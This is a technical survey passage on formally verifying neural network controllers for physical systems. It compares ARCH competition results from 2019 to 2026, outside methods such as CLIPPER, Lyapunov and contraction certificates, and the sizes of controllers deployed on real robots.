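The ARCH competition, which supplied most of the examples so far, is the only place where several verification tools attempt the same closed loops year after year. It is part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems and has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. Developers enter their own tools, and the organisers publish the results without ranking them. Since 2023 every tool has run on the same server, so timings no longer depend on each team's computer.

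| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The number of benchmarks has more than doubled, but that doesn't show that the problems are larger. The tools have clearly become better at solving them. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2019 each tool verified, on average, fewer than two of the five benchmarks. Even that average includes two cases that used a modified controller because one tool did not support the original activation function.

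For the later years, a benchmark counts as verified here if a tool proves at least one of its instances from the full initial set. By that count, the tools with sound methods averaged 7.5 benchmarks out of 12 in 2024, 6.6 in 2025 and 7 in 2026. The average fell in 2025 because immrax joined that year and verified only three benchmarks. The largest loop that any tool has verified is a better measure of the state of the art, because the average depends so much on which tools enter.

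In 2024 the organisers made three existing benchmarks harder by changing their specifications, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those of 2023. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that they kept all 12 benchmarks in 2025. They did so again in 2026, so the results from 2024 to 2026 can be compared directly.

### Largest loops verified from the full initial set

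For each measure, the table lists the largest loop that at least one tool soundly verified from every state in the benchmark's initial set. It includes only controllers with published layer sizes.

| Measure | Largest value | Benchmark | Tools that verified it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons in one network | 500 | Unicycle | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Parameters | 20,801 | TORA, ReLU controller | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
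| Hidden layers | 5 | Adaptive cruise control | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, immrax |
| State dimension | 12 | Quadrotor | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Control steps | 50 | Unicycle, quadrotor, cruise control | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach (not the quadrotor) |

None of these values changed between 2024 and 2026. The parameter record is the least certain, because it relies on the layer sizes in JuliaReach's documentation. If the controller's layers had 20 neurons instead of 100, the record would be the quadrotor's 9,347 parameters.

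The records also belong to different loops. The unicycle has 500 neurons and four state variables, while the quadrotor has 192 neurons and twelve state variables. Combining the best value from each row would describe a loop that no tool in the competition has verified.

CORA's results list 23 instances because several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition. In 2026, at least one tool verified 14 of them from the full initial set, and tools falsified seven. Spacecraft docking and CartPole remained open. The sound tools' totals, and the instances counted in them, were the same in 2024 and 2025. The one new success in 2025 was CORA's proof for the conventionally trained navigation controller, which CROWN-Reach had already verified in 2024.

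A falsified instance is a complete answer, but it can look odd without the specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, tools verify the "less robust" controller and falsify the "more robust" one, but against different requirements. The less robust controller must keep all angles and angular velocities between −1.7 and 2 for one second, while the more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach found a violation by the more robust controller within 18 control steps when every coordinate began at its highest starting value, 1.3.

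One tool in the 2024 competition, GoTube from the Viennese company DatenVorsprung, gives a weaker guarantee than the others. It solves optimisation problems to build a tube around the loop's trajectories, but the tube encloses them only up to a chosen confidence level, which was 90 percent in the competition. GoTube reported CartPole as verified in 40 seconds and the quadrotor in 8. CartPole has 500 control steps, so counting this result would raise the control-step record tenfold without any advance in sound verification. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that comparing GoTube with the sound tools may not be fair.

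### When problems entered and when tools solved them

A record can change because a tool improves or because the organisers add a problem that existing tools can already solve. The year a benchmark entered the competition therefore needs to be recorded separately from the year it was first fully proved.

| Benchmark | Entered | First full sound proof | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 2023 or earlier | 2024 or earlier | Three tools verify it |
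| Quadrotor | 2023 or earlier | 2024 or earlier | Two tools verify it |
| Airplane | Between 2020 and 2023 | None, since the specification fails | Three tools falsify it |
| Spacecraft docking | 2022 or 2023 | None | Open |
| Navigation | 2024 | 2024 | Two tools verify both controllers |
| CartPole | 2024 | None | Open on the full initial set |

CROWN-Reach verified both Navigation controllers in the year that the benchmark and the tool first entered the competition. Its developers might have managed the same proof earlier if someone had posed the problem, so the date of a first proof can be poor evidence of when that proof became possible.

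The unicycle, which has the most neurons of any loop verified in the competition, comes from a 2019 paper by Souradeep Dutta, Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan. In simulations the vehicle reaches its goal region only at the end of the ten-second horizon, so a slightly loose bound is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach therefore evaluates its result at exactly ten seconds instead of over the whole last time interval. In 2026 the proof took JuliaReach 7 seconds, CORA 8 and CROWN-Reach 11. With times this short, the tools could probably handle a wider network, but the competition has no wider version of the problem.

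For the quadrotor, the date of the first proof depends heavily on the tool. CORA and CROWN-Reach both had a full proof in 2024. In all three years, JuliaReach has verified only a much smaller initial set, which takes about 10 seconds. Covering the whole initial set would require a trillion boxes of that size, or roughly 300,000 years if they were computed one after another. JuliaReach may be able to verify somewhat larger boxes, but faster hardware alone will not make up a difference this large.

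The airplane has twelve state variables, which would put it near the top of the list, but its controller does not meet the specification. Its roll, pitch and yaw angles may start as high as 1.0, which is also the limit for the next two seconds, so some starts have no margin. In a JuliaReach run from the highest value of each coordinate, the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control steps. However much verification improves, this loop cannot be verified unless the organisers change the controller, the initial set or the specification.

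The docking benchmark has been unsolved since 2022 or 2023. The organisers credit the training procedure for its controller to a 2022 paper, and the benchmark was one of the ten in use in 2023. CORA returned "unknown" after 80 seconds in 2024, 100 in 2025 and 95 in 2026. JuliaReach verified it only for a reduced initial set, which was the same in all three years. Even GoTube, which gives a weaker guarantee, established the safety property only after its developers halved the radius of the initial set.

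JuliaReach's results also show that the number of entries marked as verified can change even when the proofs do not. In 2024, its table marked the quadrotor and docking as verified, with a note that the proofs applied to small initial sets. In 2025 and 2026, the same proofs were listed as "unknown" because they did not cover the full sets.

For CartPole, by contrast, the check marks hide a likely improvement. CORA has one in all three years, each time for a reduced initial set. In 2025 and 2026, the cart's starting position could vary by 0.08 in total. The 2024 plot of CORA's computed sets spans only about 0.02 to 0.03 in position, so that proof must have covered a narrower range of starts. The computing time rose from 26 seconds in 2024 to 241 in 2025, which would look like a step backward if only the times were compared.

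### Results in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 outcomes as essentially unchanged from 2025. In the result tables, none of the four returning tools changed its answer on any instance. NNV competed in 2025 but not in 2026, and other tools had already verified everything that it had. Any progress must therefore be in computing times, some of which the next table compares.

| Benchmark and tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
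|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 215 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | 3,465 s | 3,485 s | 3,466 s |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 37 s | 16 s | 7 s |
| TORA with ReLU, JuliaReach | 184 s | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust, JuliaReach | 1,520 s | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Attitude control, JuliaReach | 4.5 s | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust, JuliaReach | 4.5 s | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

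In 2026, CORA was about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach split the range of each position coordinate into eight pieces and the range of one velocity into two, then verified the resulting 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 subsets in parallel.

Other tools did better than CORA on some problems. CORA returned "unknown" for the less robust double-pendulum controller, a loop with only four state variables. CROWN-Reach verified that loop in 67 seconds with 225 subsets, and JuliaReach in about 14 minutes with 72. On the conventionally trained navigation controller, CROWN-Reach took a third of CORA's time. The competition's best results therefore come from different tools, and someone with a new controller would not know in advance which one to use.

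JuliaReach accounts for most of the change in 2026. Its developers rewrote the libraries that handle Taylor models, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. JuliaReach ran the ReLU task in TORA 3.5 times as fast as in 2025, and the double pendulum 2.9 times as fast. Part of this gain recovered speed lost in 2025. Compared with 2024, the two tasks ran 2.8 and 1.8 times as fast. But attitude control and the robust navigation controller became slower in both 2025 and 2026.

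For runs of a few seconds, a 30 percent change in time can easily be noise. CROWN-Reach took 5.8, 7.5 and 5.9 seconds on one of the TORA controllers, even though its three results on the quadrotor lie within one percent of each other, which suggests that neither the method nor its settings changed much.

Faster computation also does little to increase the size of the plants that can be verified. JuliaReach analyses the 240 boxes of the ReLU task in TORA one after another. At 3.5 times the speed, it could analyse about 840 boxes in the time it needed in 2025. If the extra boxes were used to divide all four state variables equally, each box would be narrower by a factor of only 1.37. This may decide a close case, but it would not make a much larger plant verifiable.

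### Why the competition may understate what tools can do

The benchmarks limit how far the records can rise. According to the reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026, no controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The same limits on neurons and layers applied in 2023.

If a tool solved the docking benchmark next year, the neuron record would rise by 2.4 percent, from 500 to 512, while the parameter record would more than triple, from 20,801 to 67,586. The state-dimension record could not rise, because no plant in the competition has more than twelve state variables. A flat series is consistent with stagnant tools, but also with rapidly improving tools that nobody has tested on a larger problem.

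The organisers choose the benchmarks by agreement with the participants, and they acknowledge that this required compromises, some of which favour particular tools. They also reuse benchmarks on purpose. Sasaki and colleagues argue that a stable selection lets the community track progress from year to year. This works for speed and the number of solved instances, but it makes growth in size harder to track. They recognise the need for harder problems and suggest larger networks, richer plants and more demanding specifications for future years.

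In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues announced plans to add hybrid plants and plants described by neural networks. The next two competitions reused the 12 existing benchmarks instead, so none of the benchmarks in the series includes the kind of physical contact a walking robot makes with the ground at every step.

The common server may limit some methods. Its published specification lists a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor. According to its developers, CROWN-Reach bounds neural networks faster on graphics processors and can handle very large networks, although it analyzes the plant on ordinary processor cores. No benchmark in the competition tests this claim with a large network.

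A problem may also remain open for practical reasons. Tools read the controllers from files in a common format, but not all tools support the same operations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention that such differences caused trouble with docking. NNV's 2024 table lists docking and seven other instances as "unknown" with a computing time of zero. These entries look more like runs that never took place than failed proofs.

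Finally, the competition covers only the tools that enter it. Verisig, VenMAS and ReachNN took part in earlier years but not from 2024 to 2026, so any progress their developers made would be missing from the results. CLIPPER has not entered, although Akinwande and colleagues tested it on several of the same problems.

### Why the competition may overstate what tools can do

Developers know the benchmarks in advance and adjust their tools to each one. JuliaReach, for example, sets its absolute tolerance for errors in the plant calculation to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums but 0.5 for docking, and divides the initial sets differently for each problem. This tuning does not make a proof less sound, but the published time covers only the final run, not the search for settings that succeed. An engineer with a new controller would have to repeat that search without knowing whether suitable settings exist.

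Tuning can also be mistaken for technical progress. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 215 to 30 seconds in 2025, when its developers reported fine-tuning the parameters for all benchmarks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not say how much of the sevenfold speedup came from new settings rather than better algorithms. The 2024 report proposed a separate comparison on unseen problems with no tuning allowed, which could have answered this, but the 2025 and 2026 reports contain no such comparison.

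Some results depend on code written for a single benchmark. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports the discrete steps and multiple networks of VerticalCAS, so the developers of both tools wrote a special algorithm for it. VerticalCAS accounts for 8 of CORA's 23 instances. These results hold for VerticalCAS under a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration, but they are weak evidence that either tool could handle another controller of this type.

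Tools sometimes solve different versions of a problem that share the same name. In 2024 CROWN-Reach scaled the output of TORA's sigmoid controller differently from the written description, and its developers noted the discrepancy. CORA verified the same instance that year, so the overall record does not depend on CROWN-Reach's result.

The difference matters more for immrax, whose continuous feedback changes the single pendulum's result from verified to falsified. When the pendulum starts from the upper corner of the initial set, it is still outside its safe range after half a second. Other tools verified every instance that immrax did, so leaving immrax out would not change any record.

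immrax's contradictory result on attitude control is harder to interpret. In 2025 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed the "falsified" mark to counterexamples that arise under continuous feedback, but the wording of the benchmark may have caused the confusion. It requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, but then asks participants to show that this requirement does not hold. The other three tools prove in 2026 that it does. Until immrax's developers clarify what their mark means, the result should count neither as a proof nor as a counterexample.

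## Larger and harder systems verified outside the competition

Researchers who publish outside the competition choose their own plants and controllers, so their papers might contain larger verified loops. Only sound proofs about the whole closed loop count here. That excludes certificates checked only on samples, such as the combined Lyapunov and barrier functions that Dawson and colleagues trained in 2022. Wei and colleagues describe those functions as lacking formal verification.

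### How CLIPPER puts the plant inside the network's graph

CLIPPER, published in September 2026, builds on two older tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly. Both turn the closed loop into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. OvertPoly encloses each nonlinear term of the plant equations between two surfaces made of flat pieces. Some of the 0-or-1 variables select a piece, and others record whether each ReLU is on or off. A general-purpose solver then searches the combinations. This encoding preserves the relations between plant and controller, but the search grows quickly, and neither tool can handle the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables and six commands.

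CLIPPER keeps the enclosures and replaces the search with linear bounds. For each plant term, it lays a grid over a box of states and stores a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at every grid point p. It then bounds the term over the whole box with one plane below and one above. For any slope a, the lower plane is a·x + b, where b is the smallest value of L(p) − a·p on the grid. The upper plane uses the largest value of U(p) − a·p instead. Every slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune these slopes the same way as the slopes of ReLU bounds.

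Take the term x² on [−1, 1] with grid points at −1, 0 and 1. Lower values of 3/4, −1/4 and 3/4 work, because the lines connecting them touch the curve from below. The upper values are 1, 0 and 1. Flat bounds then place x² between −1/4 and 1, a gap of 1.25. If the box is cut at zero, the right half allows a slope of 1, which gives

x − 1/4 ≤ x² ≤ x.

The gap is now only 1/4, and the left half gives the same gap by symmetry.

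These bounds have the same form as the linear bounds on a neuron, so CLIPPER can insert the plant terms into the network's computational graph, the chain of operations from input to output, and link the graphs of all control steps. Linear bounds passed through the linked graph capture how a late state depends on the starting state. By default, CLIPPER passes only a box from one step to the next, which takes less computation but loses this dependence. It uses the linked graph where the boxes fail to prove the specification.

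If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split either the input range of a neuron or the range of a state variable at any step. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, and makes the split with the largest estimated improvement. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in both cases. Also splitting later states reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, but took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively.

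CLIPPER split no neurons in any of the tests. On the unicycle, whose controller has 500 hidden neurons, the first pass encountered only seven unstable ones. Most of the looseness came from the plant equations. The unicycle's top rank by neuron count is therefore weak evidence about how many neurons a verifier can handle when many are unstable.

### What CLIPPER and its predecessors proved

The comparison used 12 instances from the 2025 competition and converted each plant to discrete time by Euler's method, which adds the derivative times the step length to the state. CLIPPER solved ten instances and CORA eight. But four of the 12 specifications are false in discrete time, and for those "solved" means only that a tool finished computing a reachable set. The table gives the times in seconds for the eight true specifications.

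| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 12 | 111 |
| TORA with ReLU | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 | 984 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Navigation, robust | 106 | 7.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, conventional | 865 | 265 | unsupported | unsupported |
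| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |

CLIPPER certified six of the eight true specifications and CORA certified five. Only CLIPPER certified attitude control, which CORA had already verified for the continuous plant in the competition. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER outputs each reachable set as a box aligned with the coordinate axes, which fits poorly when a turning vehicle rotates the set.

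None of the tools in the comparison, including immrax and CROWN-Reach, solved the quadrotor. The competition's record of 12 state variables therefore applies only to the continuous plant. Akinwande and colleagues ran CORA with its competition settings, which its developers had tuned for continuous plants.

The airplane also has 12 state variables, and CLIPPER computed its reachable sets over 20 steps in 15 seconds. The specification is false, so this run could not have proved it. The run shows that CLIPPER can finish the calculation for a plant of this dimension, but not that the bounds would be tight enough to prove a true property. The largest plants for which CLIPPER certified a property have six state variables.

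OVERTVerify, from a 2022 paper by Chelsea Sidrane and colleagues, certified the unicycle in four and a half hours on the same workstation on which CLIPPER took 79 seconds. CLIPPER also uses the workstation's graphics processor, so some of the 200-fold speedup comes from hardware that OVERTVerify doesn't use. If the tested version of OVERTVerify matches the published one, a proof for a 500-neuron controller was already possible in 2022. In that case, verification of this loop became much faster over four years while the neuron record stayed the same.

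Akinwande and colleagues' benchmark descriptions also list the TORA controllers' sizes, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons for the ReLU controller and three of 20 for the other two. This supports the competition's parameter record of 20,801, for which JuliaReach's documentation had been the only source.

FABRIC, published by Akinwande and colleagues in March 2026, combines forward sets with the backward sets described in the first section. It underestimates the set of states that must reach the goal, so that every state in it is certain to get there, and overestimates the set that may reach the unsafe region, so that none is left out. The goal property is proved if the forward set at some step lies inside the set that must reach the goal. Each calculation then accumulates errors over only part of the horizon. The paper covers only fully connected ReLU controllers and discrete-time plants.

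### Lyapunov functions since 2019

Chang and colleagues popularised training a controller and a Lyapunov function together in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They used two-layer networks and checked the result with dReal, a solver that searches a region for states that violate a formula. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programs for discrete-time plants and ReLU-type networks. In 2024, Yang and colleagues replaced such solvers with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, and also covered output feedback, where the controller's measurements do not reveal the full state.

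The largest plant in this early work may already have had 12 state variables. Dai and colleagues applied their method to a three-dimensional quadrotor, but they replaced its equations with a neural network trained to imitate the plant. A proof about the network does not carry over to the original equations without a bound on the difference between the two. Whether the record for state dimension has risen since 2021 depends on whether one accepts this substitution.

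Wei and colleagues reran the 2019 method on their own examples. Its certificate covered 29 percent of the chosen range of states for an inverted pendulum and 2.6 percent for a plant with three state variables. On plants with four or more, training did not converge in a reasonable time. These results come from competitors and may understate what the older method can do, but they show that a "verified" controller may be verified only over a small region.

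The method by Wei and colleagues covered 72 percent for the pendulum and 40 percent for the plant with three state variables. It covered only 5.4 percent for a cart-pole, though a standard linear controller covered just 0.19 percent. The method also allows for bounded disturbances, which the 2019 and 2021 papers do not. The table lists how long it took to prove the decrease condition on one graphics processor for a Lyapunov network with a single hidden layer.

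| Plant | State dimension | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor confined to a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

Going from four to six state variables multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. If every two additional variables multiplied it by 68 again, a plant with 12 would take about five years. This extrapolation is rough because the plants differ in their equations and in the widths of their regions. Still, faster processors alone seem unlikely to take this method much further. Wei and colleagues call scaling to very high dimensions a fundamental challenge.

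The robot arm has three rotating joints and one sliding joint, each with a position and a velocity, for a total of eight state variables. The proof allows a vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons on the tip, about the weight of a 2.5-gram object. It excludes all states within 0.24 of the target, measured across all eight state variables, even though every joint position starts within 0.59 of the target. The certificate therefore guarantees only that the arm gets near the target, which is a much weaker result than proving that it settles there.

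The Lyapunov network's smoothness also affected the running time. When the researchers halved the limit on its Lipschitz constant, the time for the arm fell from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. They point out that lowering the limit further would flatten the function and bring the numbers being checked closer to zero, so the same absolute precision would mean worse relative precision.

### A quadrotor with ten state variables

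In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) certify a larger plant with a different kind of certificate, a proof that the closed loop is contracting. A closed loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate. The loop x' = 0.6x from the first section is contracting because each step multiplies the difference between two states by 0.6. In a more complicated plant, the ordinary distance may grow for a while before the trajectories converge. The method therefore trains a second network to define a distance that depends on the state, and proves that this distance shrinks.

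The condition concerns a matrix whose entries depend on the state. For a plant with ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries. Linear bound propagation gives an interval for each entry, and the proof has to cover every matrix within those intervals. Checking every combination of endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, which is more than 10³⁰. A 1994 theorem by Jiri Rohn reduces the number to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This count doubles with each additional state variable, but 20 variables would need only about a million matrices per region, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

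How the condition is written also affects the computed bound, as is generally true with intervals. In a small example with one state variable, the proof requires an expression to be at most zero. The usual form of the expression gives an upper bound of 1.5, and a rearranged form gives exactly 0.

The quadrotor's controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, because training minimises a quantity that includes the bound. The certified region is wide. Each position coordinate may be anywhere within 10 of the centre, each velocity within 5, and roll and pitch within 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided only the roll and pitch ranges, into 100 pieces in total.

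Such a wide region is manageable partly because of the model. The accelerations depend only on thrust, roll and pitch, so the other seven state variables enter the plant equations linearly. The controller commands the rates at which thrust and the three angles change, and the model assumes the craft follows these commands exactly. The competition's quadrotor model has 12 state variables because it also includes the rotation rates and the torques that change them.

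The larger gap in the guarantee is that the proof applies only while trajectories stay within the certified region, and the method does not show that they do. Some of the simulated quadrotors left the region and later returned. The method also does not limit commands to what real motors can deliver. When the aircraft follows a planned path, its distance from the path shrinks as guaranteed if a wide enough tube around the path lies inside the region, so each flight plan needs this additional check. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both a proof that trajectories stay inside the region and bounds on the commands as future work.

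### Checking a Lyapunov function piece by piece

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies Lyapunov functions by exact enumeration. The Lyapunov function V is a ReLU network, and the boundaries where its neurons switch on or off divide the state space into convex regions on which V is linear. Hyperlyve starts in a few regions and crosses each face into the neighbouring region until it has found them all.

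The Lyapunov conditions are much easier to check within one region because V is linear there. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at every corner other than the settling point. The slope of V is also constant, so the closed loop's equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. Hyperlyve bounds that part by branch and bound, without replacing the plant with a piecewise linear approximation. Each region that fails supplies a counterexample for the next round of training. In one illustration, an eight-neuron function divides the plane into 16 regions, and ten of them fail.

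The largest neural controller in the tests has four hidden layers of 64 neurons with tanh activations. It stabilizes a two-link arm with four state variables, each of which may start within π/8 (about 0.39) of its target value. Hyperlyve found and proved a Lyapunov function with 3,010 regions in 3,194 seconds, close to the one-hour limit. Checking a valid function once took only 143 seconds, so most of the time went into training and checking candidates that failed. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN failed to check the same function within an hour, even with a graphics processor.

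Two other methods in the comparison use Zubov's equation, whose solution marks the whole region from which a plant settles. One of them, LyZNet, proved stability for a pendulum with a neural controller in 318 seconds. The other, by Li and colleagues, took about ten minutes, including preparation, while Hyperlyve needed 11 seconds. On the arm, LyZNet ran out of time, and the method by Li and colleagues either certified a vanishingly small region or produced no certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues chose these problems and gave every method an already trained controller, although some of the other methods can also adapt the controller to make it easier to certify.

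Hyperlyve reportedly certifies a larger region than LyZNet, but the two regions are not directly comparable. Hyperlyve checks its conditions inside a given box, and this check alone guarantees convergence only from starting states where V is low enough to keep the trajectory inside the box.

Two larger numbers in the paper do not belong in the record. Hyperlyve proves stability for epidemic models with up to ten state variables, but these contain no neural controller. It also took 16 minutes to enumerate the 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, but this involved no plant and no stability proof.

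Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The epidemic models with ten state variables were manageable because their Lyapunov networks had only 24 neurons and produced about a hundred regions.

The following table summarises four of the results. No loop is the largest on every measure.

| | CLIPPER, unicycle | Contraction, quadrotor | Lipschitz networks, arm | Hyperlyve, two-link arm |
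|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Network | Controller with 500 hidden neurons | Controller with 64 hidden neurons | Lyapunov network with one hidden layer | Controller with 256 hidden neurons |
| States covered | Position range 0.05 wide | Position range 20 wide | Joint positions up to 0.59 from the target | Angles and velocities up to 0.39 from the target |
| Time model | 50 discrete steps | Continuous, no time limit | Continuous, no time limit | Continuous, no time limit |
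| Property proved | Reaches the goal | Trajectories converge while inside the region | Gets near the target despite disturbances | Settles at the target |
| Computing time | 79 s | 644 s with training | 9.5 h for the decrease condition | 3,194 s with training |

### One proof for many connected machines

A proof can cover a very large state dimension if the plant consists of identical parts. Suppose that many copies of the one-dimensional loop from the first section stand in a line and influence their neighbours:

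xᵢ' = 1.1xᵢ + 0.5u(xᵢ) + c·wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the average state of the neighbours and c is the strength of the influence. The linear method showed that a single loop starting in [−1, 1] ends within 0.85 of zero. If every neighbour is also in [−1, 1], its influence adds at most c. With c no larger than 0.15, all machines therefore remain in [−1, 1] forever.

This argument works for any number of machines. With a thousand, the plant has 1,000 state variables and the controllers have 2,000 neurons in total, but the verifier analysed only one state variable, two neurons and one bounded disturbance. If the total counted as the size of the verified loop, anyone could set a record by adding copies. A fair entry gives the size of the part that was analysed and lists the number of copies separately.

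The method also depends on weak connections between the parts. The true loop shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step and would tolerate an influence of 0.4, but the loose bound excludes more than half of that permissible range. The method also suits properties that each part can satisfy individually. Whether two robots collide depends on both positions, so a separate bound on each robot may not be enough.

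Wei and colleagues list exploiting decentralised structure as future work. The epidemic models that Hyperlyve verified are networks of up to ten connected groups, but the tool analysed each network as a whole.

### Controllers that see through a camera

In 2022 Katz and colleagues used a generative network to model the camera of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by sight. The network turns the aircraft's position and heading into an artificial image. Connecting it to the controller creates a single network that maps position and heading to a steering command, so a verifier does not have to consider arbitrary images.

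Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak applied this idea to emergency braking in 2025. The car approaches a stationary obstacle, and the plant is linear with only two state variables, distance and speed. The image generator receives the distance and four additional numbers that vary the picture. Each additional number stays within 0.01 of zero and can change at every control step. The verifier therefore has to cover six inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

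The method divides the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. It first simulates 5,000 runs from each cell to find collisions, then tries to prove the remaining cells safe. Joining several control steps into one network gives tighter bounds, but each added step makes the network larger, and the researchers stopped at three steps. For a convolutional controller that acts 20 times a second, 3,868 cells remained undecided.

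Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER on these undecided cells. The simplest of their three methods counts a cell as safe if the car would stop in time under the weakest possible command, which requires no analysis of the network. This can work because drag slows the car slightly even without braking. The second method moves a box of states forward until the speed reaches zero, and the third bounds several steps together. CLIPPER settled 1,116 cells and left 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the whole range. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

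One of the three methods settled 1,105 cells, and the other two settled 44 and 9, with some overlap. If these figures follow the order in which the paper describes the methods, almost all of the improvement comes from the calculation that doesn't use the network. The result would then be much stronger evidence about the braking problem than about verifying large convolutional controllers.

Joining the networks also inflates the neuron count. Yarbrough and colleagues list a version of TaxiNet, the taxiing network, with 1,064 hidden neurons in seven layers. Four wide layers hold 1,024 of these neurons and appear to belong to the image generator. Counting a loop with this network would double the record of 500 neurons, even though the controller itself has only a few dozen. Hyperlyve divided the network into 280,217 linear regions in 78 seconds, but did not connect it to a plant.

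More importantly, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Rain, glare or an unfamiliar obstacle can lead to an image outside that set. A larger generator might reproduce camera images more faithfully, but it would also be harder to verify, and the proof would still need evidence that real images lie within the generator's range.

### Verified controllers on real machines

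The verified controllers for the largest plants described here ran only in simulation. The known verified controllers that have run on real hardware were for small systems. In 2020 Ivanov and colleagues verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then used them to drive the real car. The controllers steered using lidar, which measures the distance to the walls along many laser rays. The verification tools could handle about 40 rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

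The experiments also tested how well a proof about the model predicts the car's behaviour. Verified controllers tended to drive safely in surroundings similar to the modelled ones, but the real sensor sometimes returned faulty measurements that the model did not include. The car is a rare case in which neural controllers have been both verified and deployed, though verification required reducing the sensor to a small fraction of its resolution.

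Deploying a newer certified controller on a physical machine could invalidate its proof even if the network stayed the same. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that controllers which react strongly to small errors are sensitive to measurement noise, and suggest passing the measurements through a filter or state estimator first. A filter has memory and delays the signal, so it adds state variables to the closed loop that the certificate did not cover. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their output-feedback proofs by including a learned estimator in the loop from the start, but this makes the system to be verified larger.

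## How large deployed policies have become, year by year

Most policies on real robots have no proof at all, unlike the controllers of Ivanov and colleagues' racing car, and their sizes form a separate series. That series excludes larger versions that ran only in simulation, even if the same paper describes both. A dash in the tables below marks an unconfirmed value.

Deployed policies differ so much in size that a single series would mostly reflect which kind of robot was popular each year. Three separate series are more informative: one for compact controllers built for one machine, one for whole-body controllers for humanoid robots, and one for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

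### Compact controllers for one machine

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a network to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The network has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons and outputs a target position for each joint. Its 97 inputs are the direction of gravity (3), the body's height (1), the body's linear and angular velocity (6), the joints' positions and velocities (24), a short history of each joint (48), the previous command (12) and the operator's instruction (3). With these layer sizes, the network has 59,532 parameters.

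A network that made a real robot walk in 2019 has fewer hidden neurons than the unicycle controller in the ARCH competition, but nearly three times as many parameters as the largest controller verified there. Its size was already close to what verification tools can handle, but the robot is a much harder plant to verify.

ANYmal's body has six coordinates for position and orientation, and each of its 12 joints adds one. Including velocities, that makes 36 state variables, three times as many as any plant in the competition. The feet also make and break contact with the ground, and the motors have internal states that no sensor measures. Hwangbo and colleagues could not model the motors accurately by hand, so they trained a small network to predict the torque, using measurements from the real joints. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the simulation evaluates it once per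 joint. That adds 1,152 neurons, three times as many as the controller has, and a proof using this plant model would have to bound all of them.

Replacing the learned motor model with a simpler one would make the proof easier but possibly worthless. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with an idealised motor and with a hand-built motor model, and neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. Even a correct proof based on either simplified model would have been little evidence of how the robot would behave.

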